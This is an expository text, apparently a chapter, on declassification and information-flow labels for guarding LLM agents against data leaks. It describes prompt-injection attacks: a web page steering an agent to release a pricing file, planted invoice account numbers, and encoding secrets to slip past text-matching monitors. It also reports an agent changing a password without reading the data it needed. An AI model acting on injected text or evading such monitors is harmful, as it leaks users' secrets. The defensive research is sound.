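*Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) defines an observer's knowledge during a single run as the set of starting memories that fit everything seen so far. A smaller set means more knowledge. Before the salary program publishes anything, every combination of salaries is possible. After it publishes an average of 3,000, only combinations that add up to 9,000 remain.

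Let K₀ be the set of memories that agree with the public starting values and from which the program finishes. Let Kᵢ be the set that remains after the observer has seen i events. Each new event can only shrink the set or leave it as it was. Gradual release requires that

Kᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁ unless event i is a declassification

The observer may learn about secret inputs only from declassifications. The events the observer sees include every assignment to a public variable, as well as the final result. If a program has no declassifications, the set of secret inputs the observer considers possible never shrinks, and the condition is equivalent to noninterference.

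Gradual release is mainly a "where" policy and places no limit on what a declassification reveals. The laundering program therefore passes, because the observer learns the first employee's salary at a marked release. Delimited release has the opposite weakness, as a simplified version of an example from Askarov and Sabelfeld shows:

```
public := h
receipt := declassify(h)
```

Delimited release accepts this program because `h` is a declared expression, but gradual release rejects it because the first line reveals `h` before any declassification. The table compares the two definitions on four programs.

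| Program | Delimited release | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|
| `public := declassify(h)` | Passes | Passes |
| Copy one salary over the others, then declassify the average | Fails | Passes |
| `public := h; receipt := declassify(h)` | Passes | Fails |
| `if h then public := declassify(h1)` | Fails | Fails |

The last program fails because it declares a release of `h1` but also reveals `h` by whether the release happens. Askarov and Sabelfeld repair it by declassifying the test first and then branching on the public result. An agent that uses a secret to decide whether to request a release has the same flaw. Their later paper, *Localized Delimited Release*, combines control over what is released with control over where in the program it is released, to prevent laundering.

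Gradual release also lets a program declassify `h` and later copy `h` to a public variable without declassifying it again, because the observer learns nothing new. Broberg and colleagues argue that this suits relabelling but not a copying release, where the data should be available only from the released copy. If the user lets the agent send the delivery dates once, the agent could send them again after the user withdraws permission and still satisfy gradual release. The definition assumes an observer who remembers everything. Broberg and colleagues describe a later definition by Aslan Askarov and Stephen Chong that also considers observers who forget. The second message would be a new disclosure to an observer who had forgotten the first.

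Broberg and colleagues prefer knowledge-based definitions to comparisons of two runs, because people want a security property to limit what an observer can deduce from the run that takes place. Their general form requires that each event let the observer rule out only those further memories that the policy allows at that moment. Such policies can also include conditions. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011) uses a formal logic of knowledge to state requirements such as "whenever condition C holds, the observer considers every value of h possible". If C is "the buyer has not paid" and h is the software key, this expresses the earlier payment policy.

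### Four checks on a definition

Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles for checking the many available definitions. They tested existing definitions, including some of their own, and found violations of each principle.

Semantic consistency requires that if part of a program contains no declassification, replacing it with an equivalent part never changes whether the program counts as secure. A definition called admissibility violates this. Suppose its policy allows a secret h to leave only through a function f, and f returns its input unchanged. A program that outputs f(h) passes and one that outputs h fails, although they do the same thing.

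Under conservativity, a program with no declassification is secure exactly when it is noninterfering. Noninterference "until", which Stephen Chong and Andrew Myers designed for releases that depend on conditions, rejects this program:

```
if h > h then l := 0
```

No number is greater than itself, so the assignment never runs and nothing leaks. The definition rejects the program anyway because it includes a conservative check of the program's text.

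Monotonicity of release is the principle that adding a declassification, which only grants permission, cannot make a secure program insecure. A definition by Heiko Mantel and David Sands violates this principle because it assumes that attackers can see whenever a declassification takes place. Suppose both branches of a test on a secret assign a public variable to itself, so the program reveals nothing. If a programmer marks the assignment in one branch as a declassification, the program becomes insecure under the definition, because whether a declassification takes place reveals which branch ran.

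Non-occlusion requires that a declassification cannot hide some other leak. Delimited release violates it:

```
if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h)
```

The second branch never runs, so the program never performs a declassification. But the definition collects declared expressions from the whole program text, including code that cannot run, so the unused declaration makes the leak in the first branch count as permitted.

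The first three principles are not enough. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive policy that accepts a program if, for any two runs that start with the same public data, either the observer sees the same thing in both or at least one run executes a declassification. This policy satisfies all three principles, yet it can allow a program that makes one harmless release to leak any number of other secrets. An agent framework that stopped checking labels for the rest of a session once the user had approved one message would have the same flaw.

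Non-occlusion is also the hardest principle to establish. In *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis*, Sun, Tang and Chen (2011) proved that their own "where" policy satisfies the other three. They explain that proving non-occlusion formally would require an independent definition of secure information flow, and the principles are meant to test such definitions. Sabelfeld and Sands regard a violation of the principles as a sign of a possible vulnerability that needs an explanation, but they do not treat the principles as mandatory.

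### Measuring release in bits

A policy can also limit how much leaves. One way to measure this is by an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in a single try, which *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) uses as the basis for one of its definitions. Let X be the secret and Y be what the attacker sees. The chance of a correct guess before and after the release is

V(X) = max p(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) · max p(x|y)

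where each maximum is over the possible secrets x and the sum is over the possible observations y. Min-entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of such a chance, and it measures uncertainty in bits. The leak is the uncertainty before the release minus the uncertainty after it, as *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) sets out:

leak = log₂ V(X|Y) − log₂ V(X)

If the attacker can make only n different observations, the leak is at most log₂ n. Each term p(y) · p(x|y) is the probability that x and y occur together, which is at most p(x) and therefore at most V(X). V(X|Y) is the sum of n such terms, so it is at most n · V(X). Taking logarithms gives the bound.

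Suppose the company's maximum price is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values, or 10 bits of uncertainty. The agent may answer the supplier only with one of eight stock replies. One reply reveals at most 3 bits and raises the supplier's chance of guessing the price from 1 in 1,024 to at most 1 in 128. A series of k replies can form at most 8ᵏ sequences, so it reveals at most 3k bits. Two replies can raise the chance to 1 in 16, and three to 1 in 2. Four replies could carry 12 bits, more than enough to reveal the price exactly, so a limit on each reply protects little without a limit on the number of replies.

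The bound doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its replies, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. But n must count every outcome the supplier can distinguish. If the agent may also stay silent, there are nine possibilities, and the limit rises to about 3.17 bits. If it can choose when to reply or which address to use, those choices count too.

This kind of counting gives only an upper limit, and a tighter figure requires analysis of the program. Sabelfeld and Sands describe policies of this kind as notoriously hard to enforce, particularly for programs with loops. In *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, Heusser and Malacaria (2010) made the problem more manageable by checking whether a program's leak stays within a given limit, without computing its exact size. They applied the method to officially reported leaks in the Linux kernel and verified that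 the patches closed them. This is good evidence that the approach can work on real software, but it is much less promising for language models.

Different measures can also disagree about which program leaks more, as *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) demonstrates. Number the 1,024 possible prices from 0 to 1,023. Program A reveals the number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise reports only that it is not. Program B always reveals the last four binary digits of the number. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of average uncertainty, gives these results alongside min-entropy:

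| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Leak by Shannon entropy | 1.4 bits | 4 bits |
| Leak by min-entropy | 7.0 bits | 4 bits |
| Chance of guessing the price in one try | 12.6% | 1.6% |

Program A usually reveals very little, but one time in eight it reveals everything. It leaks less on average, but it is more dangerous if the concern is a single correct guess.

Measures of this kind don't show how harmful a release is. Twelve delivery dates that could each fall on any day of the year contain about 102 bits, and the user wants the supplier to have them. Whether the company would accept the supplier's latest offer is a single bit, but revealing it could decide the negotiation. A ten-bit limit would block the dates and allow the company's answer about the offer. Bit limits therefore make most sense for secrets such as passwords and encryption keys, where a leak is harmful only if an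 attacker learns most of the secret.

### The guarantee that is left

If the labels are correct and the system enforces its security definition, it still guarantees that secret data leaks only through the declared release. Under delimited release, an observer learns no more about secret data than the values of the declared expressions reveal. Under gradual release, an observer learns about secret data only at the marked points. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks through a program's running time or its failure to finish unless the definition includes them.

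The guarantee does not cover whether the release was wise. Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four dimensions but left it out, because the reasons for a release depend on the application and come before the code. Their definitions therefore take the declared release as given. If the user declassifies the agent's whole summary without noticing that it contains the maximum price, the supplier learns the price even though the system has worked as specified.

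A release that looks safe may still reveal a secret when combined with a later one. Suppose a company publishes the average of the three salaries from the earlier example, which is 3,000. The employee who earns 2,000 then leaves, and a month later the company publishes the new average, 3,500. The programs that publish these averages both satisfy delimited release and gradual release. But anyone who knows the number of staff can subtract the new salary total, 7,000, from the old one, 9,000, and find what the former employee earned.

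## Robust declassification: keeping attackers from steering a release

Suppose the user allows the agent to send the supplier one company file, the one that lists the delivery dates. A developer implements the release as a single reviewed instruction:

```
public := declassify(files[name])
```

The model fills in `name`. A claim on the supplier's web page that the delivery dates are in `pricing.txt` leads the model to pick that file, and the program releases it. This program satisfies both delimited release and gradual release, because it releases only the declared expression, and only at the marked point. The attacker could cause the release by influencing the file name, without reading a file or running an instruction.

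Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to rule out attacks like this one. It requires that an attacker cannot influence what a program releases, or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic later defined the property for ordinary programs in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. They place it mainly in the "who" dimension of declassification, but it is stricter than an ownership rule. The decentralised label model prevents attackers from declassifying someone else's data themselves, and robustness also prevents them from influencing a declassification by trusted code.

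### Comparing attacks

A passive attacker only watches a program's public data, while an active attacker also changes untrusted data or code. A program is robust if active attackers learn no more than passive ones. To make this precise, Myers and colleagues treat the trusted program c as having gaps, and write c[a] for the program with the attacker's code a in those gaps. The attacker's code may read and write only data that is both untrusted and public, and it may not contain `declassify`. The program is robust if, for all starting memories m₁ and m₂ and all attacks a and a′,

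c[a] looks the same from m₁ and m₂ implies c[a′] looks the same from m₁ and m₂

Robust declassification requires that if one attack cannot distinguish two sets of secrets, no other attack can either. The definition compares four runs, two for each attack, whereas noninterference compares only two.

The file program does not satisfy robust declassification. Two memories can hold the same delivery dates but different prices. The observer sees the same output from both if an attack sets `name` to the delivery file, but different outputs if an attack sets it to `pricing.txt`. The program does satisfy robust declassification if the user types the file name and nobody else can change it.

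The definition treats runs that never finish differently for the two attacks. Under the first attack, two runs look the same only if both finish. Without this requirement, an attacker could make the program hang and learn nothing, and the definition would then reject any program that released something under a different attack. Under the second attack, a run that hangs counts as matching any other, as in termination-insensitive noninterference.

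The definition also has to compare every pair of attacks, not just each attack with doing nothing. Myers and colleagues give a program that sets an untrusted variable x to 1, runs the attacker's code, loops while x is positive, and then releases a secret if x is 0. If the attacker does nothing, the program loops forever, so there is no final outcome to compare with an attack. But if the attacker sets x to −1, the program finishes without releasing the secret, and if the attacker sets x to 0, it releases the secret. Comparing these two attacks shows that the attacker controls whether the secret is released.

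Robustness makes a release much easier to review, because a reviewer who has checked what the program releases when the attacker does nothing does not have to think through every possible attack. But robustness does not limit what the program can release. A program that publishes the whole contract is robust if no attacker can affect the contract or the decision to publish it.

### Trusted data and a trusted decision

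Myers and colleagues enforce robustness by checking a program before it runs. The check permits `v := declassify(e)` only if e depends on trusted data alone and the program-counter label is trusted. They proved that every program that passes is robust.

The condition on the program counter covers the decision to release. In `if x then public := declassify(z)`, an attacker who controls x controls whether the release happens. The condition on the data is needed because an attacker may be able to alter a secret, such as data labelled (U, H), without being able to read it. The attacker could then replace it with another secret just before the release. Prompt injection gives attackers this ability, since an attacker can use a web page to instruct an agent to copy a passage the attacker has never seen.

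Under this rule, an agent with a single conversation history can no longer declassify anything once the supplier's page is in that history, because the page may influence every later decision and every sentence the model writes. The summary in the running example, labelled (U, H), cannot be declassified because the page may have influenced both its text and the decision to release it.

This version of the property assumes a single attacker. Chong and Myers's *Decentralized Robustness* extends it to systems whose participants distrust one another, so that no one can influence the release of secrets belonging to a participant who distrusts them. An agent that handles contracts with two rival suppliers would need the extended version, because either supplier might use its pages to try to extract the other's terms.

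### Why endorsement needs its own limit

A login page is not robust, because an attacker who submits a different guess learns something different. The program has to let untrusted input affect the release, so Myers and colleagues add an `endorse` operation and a weaker property, qualified robustness, which allows untrusted code and data limited influence over what the program releases. Once the programmer endorses the guess, the check accepts the program.

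Nothing in this scheme restricts what a programmer may endorse. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, show that this is dangerous with a password checker that passes the existing checks:

```
check_password(guess):
    g := endorse(guess)
    return declassify(g == password)
```

The parameter `guess` is labelled untrusted and secret, so faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can call `check_password(password)`. Copying the password into `guess` is an upward flow from (T, H) to (U, H), which the label checks allow. The function then compares the password with itself and returns true, so an attacker can log in without knowing the password.

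Another of their examples is a sealed-bid auction. Alice sends the auctioneer a bid of 500, under a label that allows its release only if both she and Bob agree. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice cannot change it, and sends it to both bidders still sealed. Bob cannot read the number, but he can compute with it, so he submits Alice's bid plus one. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid too and then opens both. Both bids are trusted by this point, so the release satisfies the rule for robust declassification, and Bob wins with 501.

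In both cases, someone endorsed a value as though an outsider had composed it, when it came from a secret the outsider could not read. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore propose transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. This rule permits endorsing a guess the attacker typed, but not a copy of the password. It also excludes Bob's sealed sum, though a number he chose himself can carry a label he can read.

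Robust declassification and transparent endorsement together give nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone who cannot read an encrypted number can still turn it into the encryption of a related number, which is roughly what Bob did. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that the type system of a small programming language enforces the combined property, and implemented it in Haskell.

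With the four labels used here, and an attacker who can read only public data, the property comes down to this:

| Label of the data | Declassify it? | Endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| (T, H), trusted and secret | Yes | Already trusted |
| (U, L), untrusted and public | Already public | Yes |
| (U, H), untrusted and secret | No, an attacker may have chosen it | No, it may contain secrets the attacker could not read |

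Untrusted secret data, such as the agent's summary, is at the top of the lattice and can be neither declassified nor endorsed. Any declassification or endorsement therefore has to happen before the agent mixes its sources. The agent could declassify the delivery dates while they depend only on the contract and the user's request, or the user could check the public web page and endorse it before the agent combines it with anything secret.

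*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) argues that the original definition of robustness has not generalised well to later programming languages or to nonmalleable flow. It restates these properties using a method from cryptography, comparing a real system with an idealised one. In its account, robust declassification tries to remove an attacker's ability to corrupt data at all, while nonmalleable flow tries to remove only the ability to make the kind of change that Bob made. Under nonmalleable flow, an attacker may still supply any public text that somebody then chooses to endorse.

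### Four policies for the email

Agent systems already check integrity and permitted readers before a tool call, and these checks give them a version of robust declassification. Costa and colleagues point out that if a system applies their integrity policy without the reader check, data can reach an unauthorised reader only when the call was made in a trusted context. They call this a form of robust declassification because such releases "can be assumed to be intentional". A system can also require a call to pass at least one of the two checks, as *Flowsh* does in its example rule for network requests, or to pass both.

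The table applies the four options to the contract example. The integrity policy here covers the call and all its arguments.

| What the agent has read, and what it sends | Label | Integrity | Confidentiality | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request; a question to the supplier | (T, L) | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The contract; delivery dates to the supplier | (T, H) | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
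| The web page; a question to the supplier | (U, L) | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Contract and page; a summary to the supplier | (U, H) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Contract and page; a summary to the company's lawyer | (U, H) | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

"Either" allows the most useful work and still stops an injected instruction from sending the price to the supplier, but it permits two other attacks. An attacker can make an agent that has read the page and nothing secret send the attacker's text to any address, or make an agent that has read both sources give the lawyer a false account of the contract. "Both" prevents these attacks, but it also blocks the delivery dates, so the user would have to approve that email separately. No column distinguishes an email with the dates from one that also includes the maximum price, because the two emails have the same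 label, (T, H).

In their experiments, Costa and colleagues assigned a policy to each of 27 tools. Five tools, including those that send emails and chat messages, use "either". Twenty-one use integrity alone, including the tools for payments, password changes, file sharing and publishing web pages. Only the tool that adds people to a calendar event uses "both".

The integrity check in these experiments is weaker than the one in the table because it checks only the call's label, not the labels of its arguments. Robust declassification requires both trusted data and a trusted decision, so this check enforces only half of the rule. Suppose the planning model has read only the contract. It has a quarantined model, which can read untrusted text but cannot call tools, write the email from the contract and the web page, and then sends the result without reading it. The call is trusted, so "either"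 permits the email, even though text on the page may have caused the quarantined model to include the price. Checking the arguments' labels as well would block the email.

### Endorsement in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues give LLMbda an explicit `endorse` operation. It takes a target label ℓ and a value v, and gives the value this label:

pc ⊔ (integrity of ℓ, confidentiality of v)

`endorse` takes the confidentiality half of the new label from the value, so a program cannot use it to make a secret public. In a trusted, public context, endorsing the (U, H) summary with the target (T, L) gives (T, H). `endorse` also joins the result with the program-counter label, so code that already depends on untrusted data cannot use it to make data trusted. If the program counter is at (U, L), the summary stays at (U, H). An attacker who gets the model to write code containing `endorse` therefore gains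 nothing, as long as the labels record that the code came from untrusted text.

LLMbda's Theorem 2 states that programs using `endorse` still satisfy termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference for an observer who can see all public data, trusted or not. Secrets cannot affect what this observer sees, except by affecting whether a run finishes, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and however the program endorses them. This holds because only the confidentiality half of a label determines what the observer can see, and `endorse` never lowers that half. Garby and colleagues call the property insulated because relabelling one half leaves the guarantee for the other intact. Exchanging the two halves gives the corresponding result for `declassify`, which cannot corrupt trusted data, and Myers and colleagues proved a similar result for their own language.

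The insulated theorem applies to programs that endorse data but release no secrets, and it holds even if an attacker influences every endorsement. Robustness is a separate guarantee for programs that do release secrets, and it limits who can influence the release.

The difference matters if a system combines `endorse` with the "either" policy. The agent can endorse the summary, raising its integrity to trusted, and then email it to the supplier, because the policy lets a trusted call skip the reader check. The summary still carries the label H, so the theorem holds, but the supplier now has the price. The theorem protects secrets in practice only if every sink checks confidentiality. Transparent endorsement would stop this leak earlier, since it forbids endorsing a summary that the web page's author could not have read.

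The theorem does not protect integrity, which `endorse` is designed to relax. In the banking test, Garby and colleagues' agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent's program endorsed them. Removing `endorse` blocks the attack, but it also reduced ordinary tasks completed from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model, and from 31 to 26 with another.

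A chain of endorsements is more dangerous than a single one. If a program endorses a web page by mistake and later turns the page's text into code, that code runs with a trusted program counter, so its own endorsements also take effect. Garby and colleagues propose a wrapper that marks every endorsed value and refuses to endorse a marked value again, and they don't let model-written code use the plain operation. They call this robust endorsement, but they have no formal definition of what it guarantees. One difficulty is that a program that lets untrusted data decide whether to endorse a value can produce the same results as one that always endorses it, so a definition based on final results cannot distinguish the two.

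### Does a trusted context show what the user intended?

The case for letting a trusted call skip the reader check rests on an argument about intention:

1. Only trusted data influenced the call.
2. No attacker wrote any of that data.
3. The user's request, together with that data, authorised the release.
4. The model did what they authorised.
5. Therefore, the user intended the release.

Label tracking can establish the first premise if it covers the arguments as well as the call. The second depends on correct labels.

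The third premise does not follow from the first two, because a user can trust a document's author without letting that author decide what leaves the company. If a colleague's memo asks for the contract to go to the supplier, the memo may be trustworthy, but the user has not agreed to send anything. In the payment task, Garby and colleagues justify the endorsement by the user's delegation, since a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to rely on that file. That seems a fair reading of the request, but it also allowed the two attacks to succeed.

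The fourth premise is the weakest, since models make mistakes on trusted data too, as with the mistyped invoice earlier. The experiments by Costa and colleagues include a subtler case, in which a user asked an agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The system had hidden the transactions' subject lines, which were untrusted, but the model could see the amounts. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the subject lines, which it needed to judge the payment. This violated no policy, because the context was still trusted only as a result of the model not reading them.

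A weaker form of the argument is defensible. If the context is trusted, no attacker chose the release, which makes the remaining mistakes easier to measure. Suppose a developer tests the agent on ordinary contracts and finds that one email in 200 includes the maximum price the company would pay. If robustness holds, an attacker cannot raise that rate, so the test is a reasonable guide to the rate on similar contracts. Without robustness, a single line on a web page might cause the leak every time. A rate of one in 200 may be tolerable if the secret is a delivery address, but if it is the maximum price, the reader check should stay on even when the context is trusted.

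## How labels pass from step to step

The guarantees described so far hold only if every piece of data has the correct label when the monitor checks it. People, configuration files or classifiers assign the labels at the sources. The pipeline computes every later label, but it cannot look inside a model to see which input passages affected which output sentences. By default, agent systems therefore assume that every input influenced the whole output, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls a "conservative over-approximation".

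### Four rules for the agent loop

Costa and colleagues apply this assumption to the ordinary agent loop. Their labelled version follows four rules:

1. A model's response takes the join of the labels on everything the model received, which means the whole conversation history and the descriptions of the available tools.
2. Before running a tool, the loop checks the labels of the request and its arguments against the policy, and stops the run if they violate it.
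3. The tool's result takes the join of the labels on the request, the arguments and every store that the tool may read.
4. Every store that the tool may write takes the same label as the result.

The third rule includes the request because the choice of what to read can also carry influence. If a web page persuades the agent to open one file instead of another, the page's author has partly chosen the text that comes back, even if a trusted colleague wrote that text.

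The fourth rule replaces a store's old label. This is safe if the tool overwrites the whole store, but a tool that adds a line to a secret log leaves the old lines in place. The tool's developer must therefore list the log among the stores the tool reads, or the log could end up with a public label.

Costa and colleagues keep each label in a metadata field attached to the message. Tool results are often nested, and a label on one part covers everything inside it. A list of emails can therefore have a single label, or separate labels for each sender and each body. Tool descriptions are trusted and public by default. If an outside company wrote one and the developer labelled it untrusted, the first rule would make every response untrusted from the first turn.

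### The contract example, step by step

In the simplest version, the agent keeps one running label for the conversation, and each tool request and its arguments take the label of the response that contains them. In the running example, the agent might fetch the supplier's page before it opens the contract.

| Step | Label of the new item | Conversation label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | (T, L) | (T, L) | |
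| The model requests the supplier's page | (T, L) | (T, L) | Passes |
| The page arrives | (T, L) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, L) | (U, L) | |
| The model requests the contract | (U, L) | (U, L) | Passes, if the policy treats reading a file as harmless |
| The contract arrives | (U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H) | (U, H) | |
| The model writes the summary and requests the email | (U, H) | (U, H) | Fails on both integrity and confidentiality |

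The file on disk is still labelled (T, H) because the tool only read it. The copy in the conversation is labelled (U, H) because the page may have influenced the request to read the file.

The order of the steps matters. If the agent opens the contract first, its request for the web page carries the label (T, H). A confidentiality check on outgoing requests blocks the fetch because the supplier's web server is not a permitted reader. The request may contain only the page's address, but the rules provide no way to confirm this, because the model wrote the address after reading the contract.

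### Branches and loops in a plan

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply similar rules to a plan that a model writes in full before any tool runs. The planning model never sees a tool's output, so a web page cannot rewrite the plan. And because the whole plan exists in advance, a checker can label every step before anything happens. A step that uses the variables x₁, …, xₙ takes the label

pc ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

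where pc is the program-counter label, which covers loops as well as branches: inside a loop, it includes the label of the list that the loop goes through.

The checker therefore rejects the earlier example of an implicit flow, in which the agent emails the supplier "yes" only if the contract's maximum price is above a million. It also rejects a loop that sends one email for each delivery date in the contract, since the number of emails would reveal the number of dates.

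The checker examines both branches of every condition because either one might run. SPA's plan language also rules out Fenton's leak, in which a skipped assignment reveals a secret. A plan can assign each variable only once, and variables set inside a branch disappear when the branch ends, so later steps cannot test whether an assignment was skipped.

Girrens and Wang tested these checks on AgentDojo, a widely used test with 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. Turning the checks on cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many plans passed untrusted tool output to tools that required trusted arguments. Successful attacks fell from four in 949 to none. Most of the protection here evidently came from writing the plan first, which stops planted instructions. Labels should matter more against planted values, such as a false account number in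 an invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the test only weakly covers attacks stored in memory that take effect during a later request.

### Labels outside the conversation

Text often leaves the conversation and comes back later, and its label has to stay attached to it. The table shows how the conservative rule applies to seven kinds of data. An embedding (second row) is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning. Search software uses embeddings to find similar passages.

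| Data | Label it takes | Where the system can keep the label | How the label can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage | Its document's label | Beside the passage in the search index | Software splits the document without copying the label |
| Embedding | Its passage's label | Beside the numbers in the index | Developers treat the numbers as harmless |
| Summary | The join of the model's whole input | In the message's metadata | Someone pastes the text into a new document |
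| Memory record | The label of the saved value | In the memory store | The store keeps only the text |
| File the agent writes | The join of what the agent read before writing | In the file's attributes | A program copies the text without the attributes |
| Message to another agent | The sender's conversation label | In the message's metadata | The connection carries only text |
| Fine-tuned model | The join of all its training data | Beside the model's weights | Developers discard the labels before training |

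In long conversations, agent software may ask a model to summarise the older messages and then delete them to save space. The summary must keep the joined label of the deleted messages, including any restricted ones, because it may contain anything that was in them.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning

The third rule works badly for search. A search tool may read every document in the index, so its result would take the join of all their labels. If one file on the company's drive is restricted to the finance director, every search result would be too.

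*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that fixes the audience before it searches for documents. For a set of users U, the system searches only D_U, the documents that everyone in U may read. Documents outside D_U cannot affect the answer, so the system satisfies noninterference for that audience. The answer's permitted readers are those who may read every retrieved passage.

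The software has to remove forbidden passages before it ranks the rest. If it picks the five best matches from the whole drive and then removes the forbidden ones, a user who receives three passages learns that two other relevant passages exist. The same filter must cover embeddings, because a similarity score shows how close a secret passage is to any sentence an attacker types.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, makes the problem harder. A model fine-tuned on every company document has the join of all their labels, so only people who may read every document can safely use it, and there may be no such person. Giving anyone else access is a declassification. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that developers typically ignore ownership and access data during training, so they may declassify information this way without noticing.

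One alternative is to train a separate model on D_U for each set of users. This also satisfies noninterference, but ten users form 1,023 possible groups, and any change in access requires retraining. With retrieval, a change in access can take effect at the next search.

Another alternative is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one user's data can affect the model. It guarantees that adding or changing one user's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Wutschitz and colleagues treat the release of such a model as a declassification. Noninterference would require both ε and δ to be zero. They note that values of ε up to 10 have stopped known attacks in practice, but at 10 the permitted factor is about 22,000. The guarantee also applies to each user's data separately, so it is weaker for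 information that several users contribute. If five colleagues each contribute a copy of the contract, the permitted factor for its contents rises from about 2.7 to about 148, even with ε at 1 and δ at zero.

Wutschitz and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval by having GPT-3 continue the abstracts of scientific articles, with each article's authors as its permitted readers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Given the first tenth of each abstract in one collection, the original model scored 10.9, a version fine-tuned on every article scored 10.6, and the original model with retrieval from the authors' other articles scored 9.71. In a sample of 50 abstracts, separately fine-tuned models scored 8.50, and retrieval from the same documents scored 8.42. Respecting labels did not reduce quality in this test, though it used only one model, which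 is now several generations old.

### Memory and files

Girrens and Wang describe an agent that, on Monday, retrieves an invoice containing an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the agent's memory keeps only the text, nothing marks the account number as untrusted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) classifies the attack on ChatGPT's memory described earlier as a violation of secure information flow.

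SPA divides each saved result into a value, a label and a description. For later planning, the planning model receives only the description, which it wrote before any tool ran, so the description contains no text from the invoice. When a plan retrieves the value, the value carries its saved label joined with the current program-counter label. Girrens and Wang also tested SPA on a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the earlier result in 90% of the cases where SPA had saved one.

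*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) deals with agents whose internals the monitor cannot see, such as closed-source coding agents. Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and observes only what crosses the machine's boundary, mainly file operations and network requests. Under its merged-label rule for files, any location the agent writes to gets the join of the labels on everything the agent read before the write. The agent therefore cannot remove a label by saving a secret to a file and reopening it, even in a new session.

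For the actions themselves, Kairos uses two finer tests based on matching text. A value that steers an action, such as a destination address, counts as trusted only if it matches something from a trusted source, apart from capitalization and spacing. A request counts as secret if it contains text that the agent read from a sensitive source. A missed match in the first test only sends the request for further review, but a missed match in the second can leak a secret.

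An agent that writes the maximum price in words would pass the second test. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an injected agent does not deliberately disguise values. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker who can plant an instruction to send the price can also instruct the agent to encode it.

Kairos sends requests that its policy cannot clear to a separate language model, which approves or refuses them. On AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as an undefended agent. When Kairos refused all those requests outright instead, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, with no measurable gain in security.

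Shell commands are harder to label, because a command can start other programs and open files that its text never mentions. *Flowsh* watches which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, then gives the command a single label:

ℓ(command) = ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted)

The command's output and every file it changes take this label, and a file that already existed also keeps its old restrictions. If the monitor misses a file access, the command takes the top label. Flowsh stores labels in extended attributes, small records that the file system keeps with each file, so the labels survive a new session or a restart. It also discards any label that a command tries to write.

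This method still over-labels. Flowsh treats opening a file as reading all of it, and ignores the order of reads and writes within a command. If one command saves a public note and then opens the contract, the note becomes secret, whereas two separate commands would leave it public. But Flowsh completed more tasks than a simpler system that gave all shell output the worst-case label, (U, H). In a test of 17 office tasks, each run three times with nobody available to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed 30 of 51 runs and the simpler system completed 18.

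### Tools that read and send in one call

A check before each call can still miss a leak if the tool both reads and sends. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential finance file and emails it to an address outside the company. Before the call, the conversation is trusted and both insiders and outsiders may read it, so a check on its current label allows the email. The tool then reads the file, which only insiders may see, and sends it. The monitor detects the restricted data only when the result comes back, after the email has gone.

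The solution is to check the label that the call will produce, which is the join of the current label and the declared label of whatever the tool reads:

({insiders, outsiders}, T) ⊔ ({insiders}, T) = ({insiders}, T)

The recipient is not in the resulting set, so the monitor blocks the call before the tool reads anything. Kravchenko and colleagues use this case to prove that checking the current label is not enough for tools of this kind (Proposition 4). The second rule in Costa and colleagues' loop has the same gap, because the third rule adds the stores' labels only after the check. A developer can close this gap by writing a tool-specific policy that takes those stores into account.

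The solution depends on accurately declaring what the tool reads. APPA checks the returned data again before adding it to the conversation, but this second check cannot undo an email the tool has already sent. Nobody can reliably declare in advance what a shell command will read, so Flowsh checks each network request when the command sends it, against the labels of everything the command has read so far. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer and checks them when the command ends.

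### Label creep

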